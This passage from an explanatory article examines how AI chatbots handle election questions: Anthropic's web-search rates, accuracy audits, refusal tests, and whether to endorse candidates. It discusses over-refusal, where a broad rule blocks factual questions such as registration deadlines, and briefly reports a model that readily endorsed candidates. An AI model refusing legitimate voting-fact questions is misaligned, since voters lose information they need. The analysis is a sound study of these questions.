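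Anthropic also tested how often its models search the web when people ask about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. The remaining answers would have relied on training data, which can't include later rule changes. A chatbot has a record of whether it has searched, so it could add "I haven't checked this against a current source" to those answers without estimating its own accuracy. The poor results for replies without citations suggest that this notice would usually be warranted. It wouldn't catch every error, because Sonnet 4.6 had web search available in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, and only 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete.

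Anthropic's other election test measured whether the models helped when they should, not whether their answers were true. It used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%), so the models almost never refused legitimate election requests in this test.

### Voting facts and endorsements

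A rule broad enough to block "Who should I vote for?" can easily block "When is the deadline?" too, since both are election questions. Voters who can't get the deadline lose a fact they need, while those who can't get an endorsement lose only the model's opinion and can still ask what each candidate proposes. Declining to endorse isn't over-refusal in the sense used so far, because no endorsement can be correct.

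Companies set different limits on their chatbots' political answers. Anthropic trains Claude to help people reach their own conclusions and to treat different political views with equal depth. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as objective by default, "with the user in control". That description leaves open what ChatGPT should do when a user insists on a recommendation. xAI had no clear election policy in June, and Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that its model would readily endorse candidates.

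Some requests fall between asking for a fact and asking for an endorsement. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that before a school board election he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked an AI which candidate matched him most closely. The voter supplies the values, and the AI compares them with what the candidates said. Disclosing uncertainty is useful here, as it isn't for a bare endorsement, because the AI can get the comparison wrong, for example by attributing one candidate's answer to another. A chatbot could mark which matches rest on a clear statement and which on a guess, and give the minute of the video where the voter can check.

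Refusing political questions also carries a commercial and political risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model when measuring political bias. Bernard doubts that refusing is itself a sign of bias, unless it is seen as a free speech issue. Declining to endorse any candidate would not be biased in the way that declining questions about one party more often than the other clearly would be. If developers score both as failures, they reward models for recommending candidates but not for expressing uncertainty about a deadline.
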